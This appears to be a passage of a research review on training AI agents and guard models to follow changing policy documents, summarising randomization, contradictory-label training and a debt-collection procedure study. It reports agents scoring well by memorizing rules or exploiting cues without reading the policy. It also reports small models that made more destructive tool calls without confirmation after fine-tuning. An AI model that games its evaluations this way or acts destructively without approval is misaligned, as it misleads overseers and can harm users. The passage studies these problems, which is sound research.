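The model also recovered better from error messages, although its training included none. Errors lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the model trained on unmodified examples. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence, since the model gave up less often after a failed call. Persistence, like the longer conversations in telecom, helps under any policy and doesn't require the model to read one.

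*AdaReasoner* (2026) describes a stronger version of tool randomization for models that work with images. Training replaces the names of tools and their arguments, and paraphrases the descriptions. Once the names carry no information, the model has to use the descriptions to find the right tool. But a description of what a tool does is different from a rule about when the agent may use it.

Varying the whole environment also helps. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 training environments raised the τ²-bench score from 27.3% to 32.4%. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from none to almost 2,000 raised the average score on four tests, including τ² airline, from 18.4% to 38.5%. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) varies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Training in one harness added 3.3 and 4.6 points in two unseen ones, while training in all three added 9.5 and 20.3 points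 in those two. None of these comparisons separates the effect of better reading of policies from that of more varied practice with tools.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning (RL) helps models transfer to changed rules, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) hurts transfer. Its tests are unusually close to a counterfactual policy. In one, the model combines four playing cards to make 24. The prompt states that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT with the same amount of computation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that switched from compass directions to left and right, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

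However, RL did not always overcome memorization. It started from a model that had already gone through SFT, and after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule and the model kept applying the old one.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of SFT's failure to generalize to training prompts that never change. They trained a Qwen model on Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right, and it solved 98% of puzzles. When the prompt gave the commands new names, such as 1 for up, its success rate fell to zero. They then kept the new prompt but scored the old commands as correct, and the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions, which is a clear case of rule memorization.

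SFT with different command names in each example brought success with unseen names to between 84% and 92%, and adding written reasoning to those examples brought it to between 97% and 100%. RL on a fixed prompt reached only 55% to 76%. These results show that SFT can teach a model to follow changed instructions, but they don't show that SFT is the better method, because no RL run used varied prompts.

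The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL used eight attempts per problem, while basic SFT used one correct solution. When SFT used as many attempts as RL (about 138,000, including 98,000 with wrong answers), it generalized about as well. SFT on a mixture of data from two models did better than RL, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the result partly depended on RL.

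AgentRobustBench also has results for SFT and RL versions of the 3B model trained on unmodified examples. After an error message, the RL version was right about 32% of the time and the SFT version about 2%. On the price and speed cases, the RL version was right about 19% of the time and the SFT version about 16%. RL's advantage was mostly in retrying after an error, and it was small where the answer depended on the text.

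RL often does better when both methods train on fixed prompts, but the choice of method matters less than the slogan implies, and the data matters more.

### What should carry over to policy documents

The result most likely to carry over to policy-following agents is that models ignore instructions that never change during training. An agent trained on τ-bench airline sees the same policy in every episode, just as Lin and colleagues' model saw the same four Sokoban commands. This shortcut doesn't depend on anything specific to puzzles. But a policy has many more than four rules, so an agent may memorize the common ones and still look up the rest.

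The effect of SFT coverage probably carries over too, since SFT on nine other scenarios usually lowered telecom scores. Step-by-step reasoning plausibly helps, but this is less certain. It helps an agent compare a 21-hour gap with a cancellation limit, but the agent can do the comparison correctly and still use a limit it remembers from training rather than the one in the policy document.

None of these studies tested adding irrelevant text when the agent also has a policy document, and doing so could hurt transfer. An agent can safely ignore a blue wall in ALFWorld, but if it learns to skip unfamiliar text, it might also skip an unusual policy clause that may decide the case. The link between longer states and better transfer is also hard to apply to policy documents, because an unchanging policy adds thousands of characters without giving the agent anything new to process.

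When an agent trains on the games in sequence, retaining what it learned earlier is always good, because the rules of WebShop don't conflict with those of TextCraft. But an agent that moves from an airline with a 24-hour cancellation window to one with a 12-hour window should keep its skill at checking dates and stop using the old limit. Testing this would require training an agent on two airlines with conflicting rules, one after the other, then testing it separately with each airline's policy and with a third policy it has never seen.

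## Why would changing the rules during training teach a model to read them?

An agent that always trains under the same policy can earn full reward by memorizing it. Policy randomization changes the rules between training episodes, so that no fixed set of rules earns full reward. Developers can calculate how much of the reward depends on reading the policy, and it is often less than they would hope.

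### What an agent can score without reading

Suppose each training episode combines a case h with a policy P, and the developer picks the policy at random without regard to the case. An agent that ignores the document takes the same action in a given case whichever policy it receives, so it is right only under the policies that call for that action. The best it can do is to choose the action that is right most often. Its average score is therefore at most

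E_h [ max_a Pr(right(h, P) = a) ]

The highest score an agent can get without reading its policy is, for each case, the total probability of the policies that share the most common right action, averaged over all cases. An agent that reads perfectly scores 1, so the difference between the two scores is the reward that depends on reading.

Suppose an airline's cancellation window is equally likely to be 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours, and customers ask to cancel at a uniformly random time within 96 hours of booking.

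| Hours since booking | Windows that allow cancellation | Best guess | Chance it is right | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | All four | Cancel | 100% | 12.5% |
| 12–24 | 24, 48 and 72 | Cancel | 75% | 12.5% |
| 24–48 | 48 and 72 | Either | 50% | 25% |
| 48–72 | 72 | Refuse | 75% | 25% |
| 72–96 | None | Refuse | 100% | 25% |

An agent that doesn't read the policy can score at most 75/96, or 78%, so only 22 points of reward depend on reading. It can reach that ceiling just by memorizing τ-bench's 24-hour window and applying it to everyone.

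A high score from memorization can also make an agent slower to learn to read. An agent that is still bad at reading might compare the booking time with the written window correctly 75% of the time. If it relied on the document for every customer, it would score 75%, less than it gets from the memorized window. Reading would improve its score only for customers between 24 and 48 hours, where it would otherwise be right half the time.

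GRPO can reinforce only actions the agent tries, so the agent must also sometimes try to cancel for a customer who booked 30 hours ago. Training reinforces those attempts under a 48-hour window and discourages them under a 12-hour one. These effects largely offset each other unless the model connects them to the window stated in the policy. SFT creates similar pressure because a model that ignores the policy can do no better than assign each action a 50% probability for this customer. It can reduce its error further only by using the policy text.

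If a developer randomizes the cancellation window and leaves the baggage allowance alone, the agent can still memorize the baggage allowance.

### Choosing cases where the policies disagree

A developer can make reading more valuable by choosing the cases. If all customers call between 12 and 72 hours after booking, the ceiling on accuracy without reading the policy falls to 65%, and if they all call between 24 and 48 hours, it falls to 50%. Sampling within an hour of the thresholds also works, but better at 24 and 48 hours than at 12 and 72. With equal numbers of customers near all four thresholds, the ceiling is still 75%, because at least three of the four windows give the same answer near 12 and 72 hours. Using only the 24- and 48-hour thresholds lowers it to 62.5%.

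Picking the policy first and then generating customers close to its window would be a mistake, though, because the calculation above assumed that the policy doesn't depend on the case. Under the 48-hour policy, for example, one customer might call at 47.5 hours and another at 48.5. If the developer does the same for every window, customers at those times appear only under the 48-hour policy, so the right action is always to cancel at 47.5 hours and to refuse at 48.5. An agent could learn these patterns and score 100% without reading the policy.

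A safer method is to use every case equally often under two policies that require opposite actions, as in a counterfactual test. A model that ignores the policy can then get at most 50% right. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a test set for guard models, which check text against rules. The test set has 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. One scenario violates the first rule and complies with the second, and the other does the reverse. A program assigns the labels by comparing numbers with thresholds.

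A classifier based on word frequencies scored exactly at chance on these examples, and the guard models did little better. A general-purpose language model that had to answer in one token got none of the groups of four fully right. When it could reason step by step first, it got 74% of a sample of 40 groups right.

Sadhu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the crossed examples, using the internal activations of frozen language models as input. The best classifier got 11% of the groups right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Removing the shortcuts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to apply the rule. The model also needs a way to compute the answer, which for numerical limits may mean reasoning before it responds.

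### Cues that reveal the rule

Training data can contain other hints about which rule applies. Suppose the four cancellation windows belong to four fictional airlines, and each policy begins with the airline's name. The agent can then memorize one window per name and score 100% without reading the rest of the policy. This shortcut still works nearly as well when the link is imperfect. If the name predicts the window 90% of the time, and the other three windows share the remaining 10% equally, an agent that goes by the name scores about 96%.

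*Wayfinder* (Romero and Karypis, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a model that chooses which of a company's resources, such as email or an issue tracker, an agent should search. During training, the model could memorize that coding questions go to resource A, but resource A may hold something else at the next company. Romero and Karypis replaced the names with anonymous labels and reassigned the labels in every training attempt. The model's F1 score for choosing resources rose from 45.4 to 50.7 on a dataset with two environments but fell from 68.4 to 67.9 on one with 16. They conclude that the technique helps most when training environments are scarce. The gain is uncertain because the smaller dataset has only about 30 test queries per environment, but reassigning names is a simple precaution when a developer has only a few simulated businesses.

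The wording of a case can also be a cue. If customers with forbidden requests always sound pushy, an agent can learn to refuse pushy customers. Something like this may have happened in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which trained guard models to apply rules that users write themselves. Sadhu and colleagues found that a word-frequency classifier that ignored the policy scored 0.98 on the accompanying dataset (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even though such varied policies ought to encourage reading.

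*LPG* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted only the rule a conversation violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The models differ in size and training, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. But the result fits the argument that training on varied policies does little to teach a model to read them if the conversation alone predicts the label.

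Even without such cues, four windows are few enough to memorize. An agent could use the number in the document only to recognize which of four stored rules applies, then fail when a new airline has a 36-hour window. To prevent this, a developer needs many variants, and some must appear only in testing.

### A game with new rules in every episode

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) tried this on a large scale with a game called Read to Fight Monsters. The player moves around a grid that contains two monsters and two weapons. The goal might be to defeat the Order of the Forest. A document lists the monsters on each team and the weapons that beat each element, for example that fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. If the grid contains a fire goblin and a poison bat, the player has to work out that the goblin is the target, pick up the fanatical sword instead of the arcane hammer,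 and attack. A win earns 1 and a loss earns −1.

Each episode assigns monsters to teams and weapons to elements at random, and the document describes the new assignments in random order. The game has more than 2 million possible environments, and no complete assignment appears in both training and testing. The agents were small neural networks trained with RL, not pretrained language models.

The table shows the percentage of games that three agents won in the simplest version.

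| Agent | Training assignments | New assignments | New assignments, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 24 | 25 | 13 |
| FiLM, an earlier design | 49 | 49 | 32 |
| txt2π, the new design | 84 | 83 | 66 |

On the original grid, every agent did as well with new assignments as with the training ones, but an agent can do this while ignoring half of what it should read. Zhong and colleagues also tested stripped-down versions of txt2π, which won about 49% of games. These agents often picked up a random weapon and then attacked the right monster. They used the text to find the monster but guessed between two weapons, which limits an agent to winning 50% of games. The convolutional network's 25% is what an agent would get by guessing both the weapon and the monster.

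The full version has moving monsters, several monsters per team and more natural sentences. Agents that started training on it won only 23% of games. After a curriculum that added these difficulties gradually, they won 65% with the training assignments and 55% with new ones. On a larger grid, they won 61% and 43%. Human players solve the game consistently. Results varied between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 27 points in these tests.

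Randomization made reading necessary in this game, but the agents also needed a suitable design and a gradual curriculum to learn to read. A modern language model can already read, so it should find the right strategy much more easily. But it also already has expectations about refunds, while these agents had no reason to expect a fanatical sword to beat a fire goblin.

### Giving the same post contradictory labels

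Content moderation is closer to customer service, because platforms write their own rules and often disagree with each other. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to read a content policy and a post and give a one-token verdict. They trained it on the same posts labeled under many conflicting policies, a method called contradictory example training.

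They covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each subject they wrote five policies, ranging from very permissive through moderate to very strict. For some subjects they also made three to five small edits to each policy, such as removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. An attack on that group then violates the original policy but not the edited one. This gave about 15 to 25 policies for each of these subjects.

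The method depends on clear policies. If a policy just bans "offensive content", a model can do well by relying on general ideas about what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure called binocular labeling to find and fix unclear wording:

1. A person writes a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labels the same posts under both versions.
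3. People review only the posts with different labels. They correct the labels and revise the policy.
4. The cycle repeats until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

This saves a lot of human labeling, but agreement between the two versions doesn't prove that the labels follow the text. The tool might apply the same unwritten assumption under both versions, and people wouldn't review those posts. CoPE may therefore have learned some of GPT-4's assumptions along with the rules.

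The next table gives F1 scores on posts and policy variants that were not in the training data. Ethos is an outside dataset with its own definition of hate speech. ShieldGemma is a Google model with fixed categories of harmful content.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 | – |
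| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | 52 |

These are strong results for a small model, but they don't show how much the contradictions contributed. Chakrabarti and colleagues report no ablation, such as training the same model on the same posts with only one policy per subject. ShieldGemma's scores suggest that a model can do fairly well without adapting to the policy, although the researchers tested it only on policies that fit its categories. An extreme post probably violates every hate-speech policy and a harmless one violates none, just as all four airline windows allow a cancellation after six hours. The most informative score would cover only posts whose label changes between policies.

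### What the ablations show for images

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of this kind, along with ablations, for models that check images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that developers trained and tested several earlier guard models, including LlavaGuard and Llama Guard, under a single fixed policy. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the same image appears under policies that block it and policies that allow it. For example, a medical education site may permit nudity that a family site bans. Three vision models describe each image, and a program applies the rules to the majority description. This avoids ambiguity more directly than binocular labeling does.

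Their main measure, like the pair score for agents, is the share of changed verdicts that a model gets right under both policies. On 12 held-out policies, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B got none right, and SFT on varied policies raised this share to 67%. Shuffling the order and names of the policies during SFT raised the average F1 score over familiar and held-out policies from 65.7 to 72.9, but lowered the share on held-out policies to 57.5%. Like rewording a refund rule, shuffling removes some shortcuts without changing what any rule means.

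A second stage of training used matched pairs, in which policy P⁺ blocks an image and policy P⁻ allows it. It added the loss

max(0, m − [s(block | P⁺) − s(block | P⁻)])

where s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is the margin that the researchers wanted between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score both times, so its loss stays at m. The only way to reduce the loss is to respond to the difference between the policies.

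With this loss, the average F1 score rose to 76.9 and the share of changed verdicts on held-out policies rose to 70.4%. Training on the matched pairs without it reduced the F1 score to 59.2, well below its level at the start of the second stage. This suggests that contradictory examples are not enough by themselves and may need a training signal that compares the two answers directly. However, the final model beat plain SFT on held-out changes by only about three points, so most of the improvement on this measure came from training on varied policies.

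New policies remained harder than familiar ones. The final 7B model's F1 score was 86.8 on policies from the training families and 67.0 on the held-out ones. For the 3B model, the scores were 85.6 and 47.8. The 16 policies in the familiar part of the benchmark evidently weren't enough to teach a small model to apply whatever policy it is given.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the untrained Qwen3.5 models, but Song and colleagues found that versions trained to reason did worse than those trained to answer immediately. This result differs from that of the crossed test by Sadhu and colleagues, perhaps because checking whether an image shows a medical setting takes less calculation than comparing numbers.

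### Asking different questions about the same text

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to train a 3-billion-parameter guard model. Each example pairs some content with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text describes physical violence. For 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it fell into one harmful category but not a similar one, and wrote a question about each category. A text that encourages arson might get a "yes" for violence and a "no" for a similar category. A model that detects only that the text is harmful can't answer both questions correctly.

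CoPE's training data keeps the subject the same and changes what the policy allows, while Shieldstral's changes the subject of the question. Refund rules are more like CoPE's policies, because an agent usually knows that a customer is asking about a cancellation and the difficulty is in the limits and exceptions. Shieldstral's short questions contain few limits or exceptions.

However, none of the 52 specific categories in the test exactly matched any of the 73 in the training data. Calvi and colleagues report these percentages on their validation set.

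| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Generated data added | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 86.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The original model always answered "no", so its accuracy implies that "yes" was correct in about 62% of cases. A model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 77, higher than that of the version trained on public data, so the jump to 84.4 is less impressive than it looks. The other columns imply that the generated data raised the share of wrong "yes" answers on similar categories from under a tenth to about half, although the paired questions should have prevented this mistake.

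Much of the final improvement came from merging this model's weights with those of the public-data version and a general instruction-following model. Merging cut the wrong "yes" answers to about one in eight. The merged model scored 91.3 on the separate test set, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, scored 94.1.

### Why judging is easier than acting

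*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a guard model can apply rules in a new domain. The model, PolicyGuard-4B, reads one rule and a list of a web agent's steps, then decides whether the agent broke the rule. One rule, for example, forbids clicking "Delete" before a confirmation step. The benchmark combines 733 records of agents' actions with 2,195 rules to make about 60,000 pairs, so each record appears with about 80 rules on average.

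The records come from a shop, the shop's administration site, GitLab, Reddit and a map service. Wen and colleagues trained the model on four of these domains and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each domain had been held out once. Average accuracy was 93.3% in the training domains and 90.8% in the held-out ones, with little variation between domains. The untrained Qwen3-4B model scored 69.0% on the benchmark's ordinary test set.

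This is good evidence that the skill transfers, with some reservations. A language model produced most of the labels, and people who relabeled a sample agreed with 89.8% of them, so differences between scores above 90% aren't very informative. Some shortcuts may also work in every domain. To balance the data, the researchers paired some records with randomly chosen rules that the agent hadn't broken. A model could learn to answer "no violation" whenever the rule and the record have little in common, which requires looking at the rule but not applying it.

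An agent that has to follow the same rules has a harder task than PolicyGuard, which receives the one rule in question and a finished record containing most of the relevant facts, and only has to answer yes or no. The agent has to find the rule among dozens, collect the facts by asking the customer and calling tools, and choose a permitted action that solves the customer's problem.

An agent's mistakes also add up over a conversation. If it made ten independent decisions and got each one right 90.8% of the time, it would get all ten right in only 38% of conversations. Agents also get less guidance in training, because ordinary GRPO gives them only one reward per conversation, while a guard model gets a label for every verdict. A method that works for guard models may therefore fail for agents trained on randomized procedures.

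Wen and colleagues also used PolicyGuard to check a web agent's actions before they took effect. When it detected a violation, it blocked the action and the agent tried again. It blocked 72% of the actions that broke a rule, but blocking an action doesn't show the agent what to do instead, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages would fit 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the gain may be only three tasks.

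## Can an agent trained on hundreds of generated procedures follow a new one?

Guard models only judge what an agent has done. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained an agent to act under varied rules. The agent makes debt-collection calls in Thai and is given a procedure, which is a policy written as ordered steps with conditions. They generated hundreds of procedures for training and tested the agent on four it had never seen.

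Thai law sets part of every debt-collection procedure. A collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor, and may not disclose the debt. A collector who reaches the debtor must give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. Each creditor adds its own rules, such as the order of the disclosures, how many times the agent may ask for payment, and which code it must record for each outcome.

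### One file with four uses

Each procedure is a single machine-readable file in a format called FlowSpec. A representative file has 15 states (the steps of a call), 7 tools, 15 types of customer event, 35 constraints, 16 routes for answering common questions and 57 approved sentences. Each state lists the tools that the agent must call on entering it, what the agent may say there, and which state follows each customer event. Software uses the same file to produce four things:

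- The agent's instructions, which describe the states, the transitions and the constraints.
- The limits on its tools. For example, the account lookup works only after the caller confirms their name, has to happen before the agent discloses the balance, and works once per call.
- The training examples. A program follows the states through a sequence of customer events and works out the correct tool calls and sentences.
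- The tests. The same program works out which tools, sentences and outcome code each test conversation requires.

The agent speaks only by calling a reply tool with the numbers of one or more approved sentences, and the software fills in details such as the balance.

This design makes transfer easy to test because every new procedure comes with its own answer key. However, the program can check only some of the rules. In the representative file, 27 of the 35 constraints are given to the agent as plain text, and no test covers them.

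### What varied between procedures

The researchers started with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for appointment reminders, delivery notices, telephone surveys and entertainment-related calls. A program altered these to make 340 new ones.

| What varied | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Tool names | Drawn from a pool of names for each tool's role |
| Argument names | Replaced with other names |
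| Identity check | Comes first in 40% of cases |
| Limit on payment requests | Drawn from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| Condition on account lookups | Applied in 35% of cases |
| Option to arrange a callback | Removed in 30% of cases |
| Common questions | Up to four optional ones removed |
| Approved sentences | Extra phrasings for at least four items |
| Additional generic tool | Added in 35% of cases |

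Each training conversation also had its own random numbering and order for the approved sentences. With fixed numbers, an agent could have learned that sentence 12 is always the greeting and stopped looking at the list.

Only some of these changes, such as a new payment limit or an earlier identity check, affect which step is right. Even then, an agent could guess fairly well without reading the procedure. If each entry in the list of limits is equally likely, an agent that always assumes a limit of two is right in half the procedures.

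The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,506 of the generated conversations, which came from 297 procedures. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. Training took about five hours on one GPU.

### Why they withheld a whole lineage

A lineage is a base procedure and all the versions made from it. These versions can be very similar. Of the 340 generated procedures, 255 have the same number of states as their base. Setting aside individual procedures at random would have left similar versions of most of them in the training data, and an agent could have done well by memorizing what those versions had in common.

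They therefore excluded one entire lineage, leaving the 297 procedures from the other seven. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) similarly splits agent skills by code repository so that related skills don't appear on both sides of the split.

One of the four test procedures comes from the withheld lineage. The other three are new, but training included other procedures from their lineages. The withheld procedure is for debt collection, and training still included three other debt-collection lineages, so it tests whether an agent can handle a new company in a familiar industry. An agent that had memorized the legal duties common to all collectors would still get those duties right on this procedure.

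### What improved

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues separate two kinds of check. Documented checks test whether the agent calls the tools and records the outcome code that the procedure requires. The right answer in a grounded check depends on the conversation, since these checks test whether the agent's tool arguments match what the caller said and whether its sentences belong to the path the call took.

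| Measure | Related lineages, before | Related lineages, after | Withheld lineage, before | Withheld lineage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented checks | 53/75 (71%) | 75/75 (100%) | 56/84 (67%) | 78/84 (93%) |
| – Required tools | 42/53 | 53/53 | 45/63 | 60/63 |
| – Outcome code | 11/22 | 22/22 | 11/21 | 18/21 |
| Grounded checks | 123/127 (97%) | 145/145 (100%) | 117/117 (100%) | 132/132 (100%) |
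| Checkable constraints | 95/96 | 96/96 | 125/126 | 126/126 |
| Scenarios passed | 7/22 | 22/22 | 8/21 | 18/21 |

A scenario passes only if every check in it passes. In the withheld lineage, 10 scenarios went from failing to passing and none went the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The final pass rate of 18 out of 21 is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 95%. That interval doesn't account for variation across other withheld lineages.

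The perfect grounded score is less impressive than it looks, because these checks count only what the agent did, and an agent that skips a required call can't get its arguments wrong. On the withheld lineage, the untrained agent made 46 tool calls and the trained one made 61.

The constraints include limits on payment requests, the closest thing here to a refund window. The untrained agent already satisfied 125 of 126 constraint checks, so the study can't show that training helped with such limits. Many of these checks may also have been easy to pass. For example, a limit of two requests makes no difference if the caller agrees to pay after the first.

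### Reading the procedure or learning to finish the paperwork?

The gain came from calling the required tools and recording the right outcome. Since tool names and outcome codes differ between creditors, the trained agent presumably got many of them from its instructions. This is better evidence that the agent reads its policy than a higher telecom score after airline training, because the documented checks test only behavior that the procedure determines.

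But part of the gain could come from a general habit. Every training conversation came from a program that called each required tool on time, so the agent may have learned to complete required steps reliably under any procedure. On one of the related procedures, it went from passing none of eight scenarios to passing all eight, which suggests that training fixed a mistake it had been making on nearly every call. It would help to know whether the untrained agent usually recorded the wrong code or none. If it usually recorded none, a habit of always recording something could explain much of the improvement.

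Unfamiliarity with the reply tool probably explains less of it, because the agent already delivered 67 of the 71 required sentences in the withheld lineage before training.

Choosing from approved sentences also makes the task easier than ordinary customer service. The agent can't tell a caller about a rule that doesn't exist, as GPT-5 did in the airline tasks. It can also infer parts of the procedure from the list, since a creditor that doesn't offer callbacks has little reason to include sentences about them. And the simulated callers followed fixed scripts in text, so the agent didn't have to handle transcription errors.

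### When the instructions, training and tests share a mistake

The researchers audited FlowSpec files and the material generated from them, and found 11 defects. Their tests exposed eight. For example, in about 1% of generated conversations, the agent disclosed a balance to a caller whose identity it hadn't verified, which Thai law prohibits.

The tests missed the other three because the specification, the training examples and the tests all had the same fault. In three procedures, a caller's silence led to the code for a successful call, so an agent that records silence as a success there matches its training examples and passes its test.

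This is a serious problem for a creditor, but it matters less for measuring policy reading. If the written procedure requires recording silence as a success, an agent that does so is following the document. A defect that appears in the training examples and tests but not in the written instructions would be worse, because it would reward the agent for ignoring its instructions.

### Earlier tests on unseen flowcharts

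Testing agents on procedures they haven't seen goes back at least to FloDial, a set of 2,738 conversations about car and laptop problems. Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, based these conversations on 12 troubleshooting flowcharts. For the transfer test, they trained a system on eight flowcharts, tuned it on two and tested it on the other two.

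Their system first picked the relevant part of the flowchart or a help page, then used GPT-2 to write a reply. It picked the right text for 79% of replies on familiar flowcharts and 59% on new ones. It made every choice correctly in 32% of conversations on familiar flowcharts and 13% on new ones. When the researchers supplied the right text, the replies were almost equally good on familiar and new flowcharts, so the system's main difficulty was tracking its position in an unfamiliar flowchart.

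*PFDial* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used many more flowcharts, training models on 12,705 single steps from 440 of them. Given a flowchart, the current step and the user's message, the model had to name the next step. On 80 new flowcharts, a trained 7B Qwen2.5 model was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o without this training.

This skill did not carry over well to whole conversations. In *FloCA*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 7B model on the PFDial data. It followed the full correct path in 75.6% of conversations on familiar flowcharts but only 37.5% on new ones. A fine-tuned 8B Llama model never followed the full path on new flowcharts, and in 48% of these conversations it gave an empty answer or named a step that didn't exist. The new flowcharts also had more than twice as many branches, so novelty wasn't the only difficulty.

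PFDial has more training procedures than the debt-collection study by Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues but a worse result, so a large number of procedures isn't enough by itself. The debt-collection study used a newer model and trained it on whole conversations, and either difference could explain its better result. Its scenarios also test whole calls, so passing 18 of 21 is stronger evidence than a similar score on single steps would be.

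RL on generated procedures has produced gains too. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used one set of formal rules to score an agent's tool calls, block forbidden ones and provide a training reward. They trained a 4B model on 300 examples from 15 workflows, varying which tool filled which role. On held-out tests with new workflows and new tool names, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. These workflows involve simple arithmetic and no customer, so what the model had already learned about businesses couldn't interfere.

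### A larger model without the training

The 9B model passed 15 of the 43 debt-collection scenarios before training and 40 after. An untrained 27B model passed almost as many, 37. Training was still clearly useful for these researchers, because their clients have a single 40 GB accelerator, which can't hold the 27B model at 16-bit precision.

The difference between 40 and 37 is too small to show that the trained model is better. The trained model failed three scenarios and the larger one failed six. However many of these failures they share, a paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.25. Scores can also change between runs. When the researchers ran one model twice on the same scenarios, they got 8 and then 9 successes out of 21.

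This result makes it less likely that an agent needs hundreds of generated procedures to learn to follow one. A capable enough model may already be able to do it without that training, which would then mostly help smaller models catch up. The two models may still succeed in different ways. The 27B model is very unlikely to have memorized these procedures, while the trained 9B model might be relying partly on patterns it learned from the other debt-collection lineages.

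Nobody trained the 27B model on the same data, and because it had only six failures left to fix, these scenarios would be a poor measure of how much training helped. Larger models can benefit from fine-tuning in other settings. In *FACET* (2026), training on the same 1,200 examples of work in a computer terminal added 7.1 points for a 4B model, 8.2 for a 9B model and 6.8 for a 27B model. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports that training a 27B model on 207 customer-service conversations raised its score from 31 to 100 out of 114 tasks. But those conversations came from the same benchmark as the test, so memorized rules could account for some of the gain.

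Very small models may transfer less. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), three small models solved between 69% and 99% of familiar tasks after SFT but only 35% to 54% of shopping tasks with unseen tools. Qwen3-4B solved 83% of those shopping tasks. Training also increased the number of destructive tool calls that each of the three models made without confirmation in the shopping tasks, from one or two to between 6 and 45.

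### The missing control experiment

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues did not train a version without randomization, and they do not attribute the improvement to randomization. They also did not test what happens when a creditor revises a procedure the agent has already learned.

An experiment on Laya, the model that chooses between named options, shows what such a control can reveal. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Laya with the same recipe, but one also saw copies of some examples with randomized option names. With the ordinary names, the two versions were right 86.4% and 87.5% of the time. They then moved each name onto another option's description. The plain version followed the misplaced name in 59% of cases and the randomized version in 11%. In a second pair of models, tested on types of question they had not been fine-tuned on, the figures were 68%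 and 27%.

An ordinary test would have missed this difference almost completely, and the 43 debt-collection scenarios are an ordinary test in this sense.

The type of randomization also mattered. Replacing names with letters, numbers or random strings barely helped, and the model still followed the misplaced name 52% of the time. Moving names onto the wrong descriptions during training cut this to 7%. *Hammer* (2024) trains models to use tools with random strings as names, and renumbering the approved sentences in FlowSpec is similar. Such changes may do much less to make an agent read its rules than changing the rules themselves.

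A control for the debt-collection study should therefore vary names and rules separately:

| Version | Names, numbering and wording | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Names only | Randomized | Fixed |
| Rules only | Fixed | Randomized |
| Both | Randomized | Randomized |

All four versions would start from the same 9B model, and each would train on 2,506 conversations from the same seven lineages. The fixed version would use only the seven base procedures, with about 358 conversations for each.

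The test would then use pairs of procedures that differ in one rule. For example, if a caller refuses the first request for payment, the agent should end the call when the creditor allows only one request, but ask again when the creditor allows three. Another pair could swap the meanings of two outcome codes. Half of the pairs would come from the withheld lineage, and half would be revisions of the base procedures used in training. A third set would only reword the rules, as a control. People should write the answer keys for a sample of the pairs to check for faults in FlowSpec.

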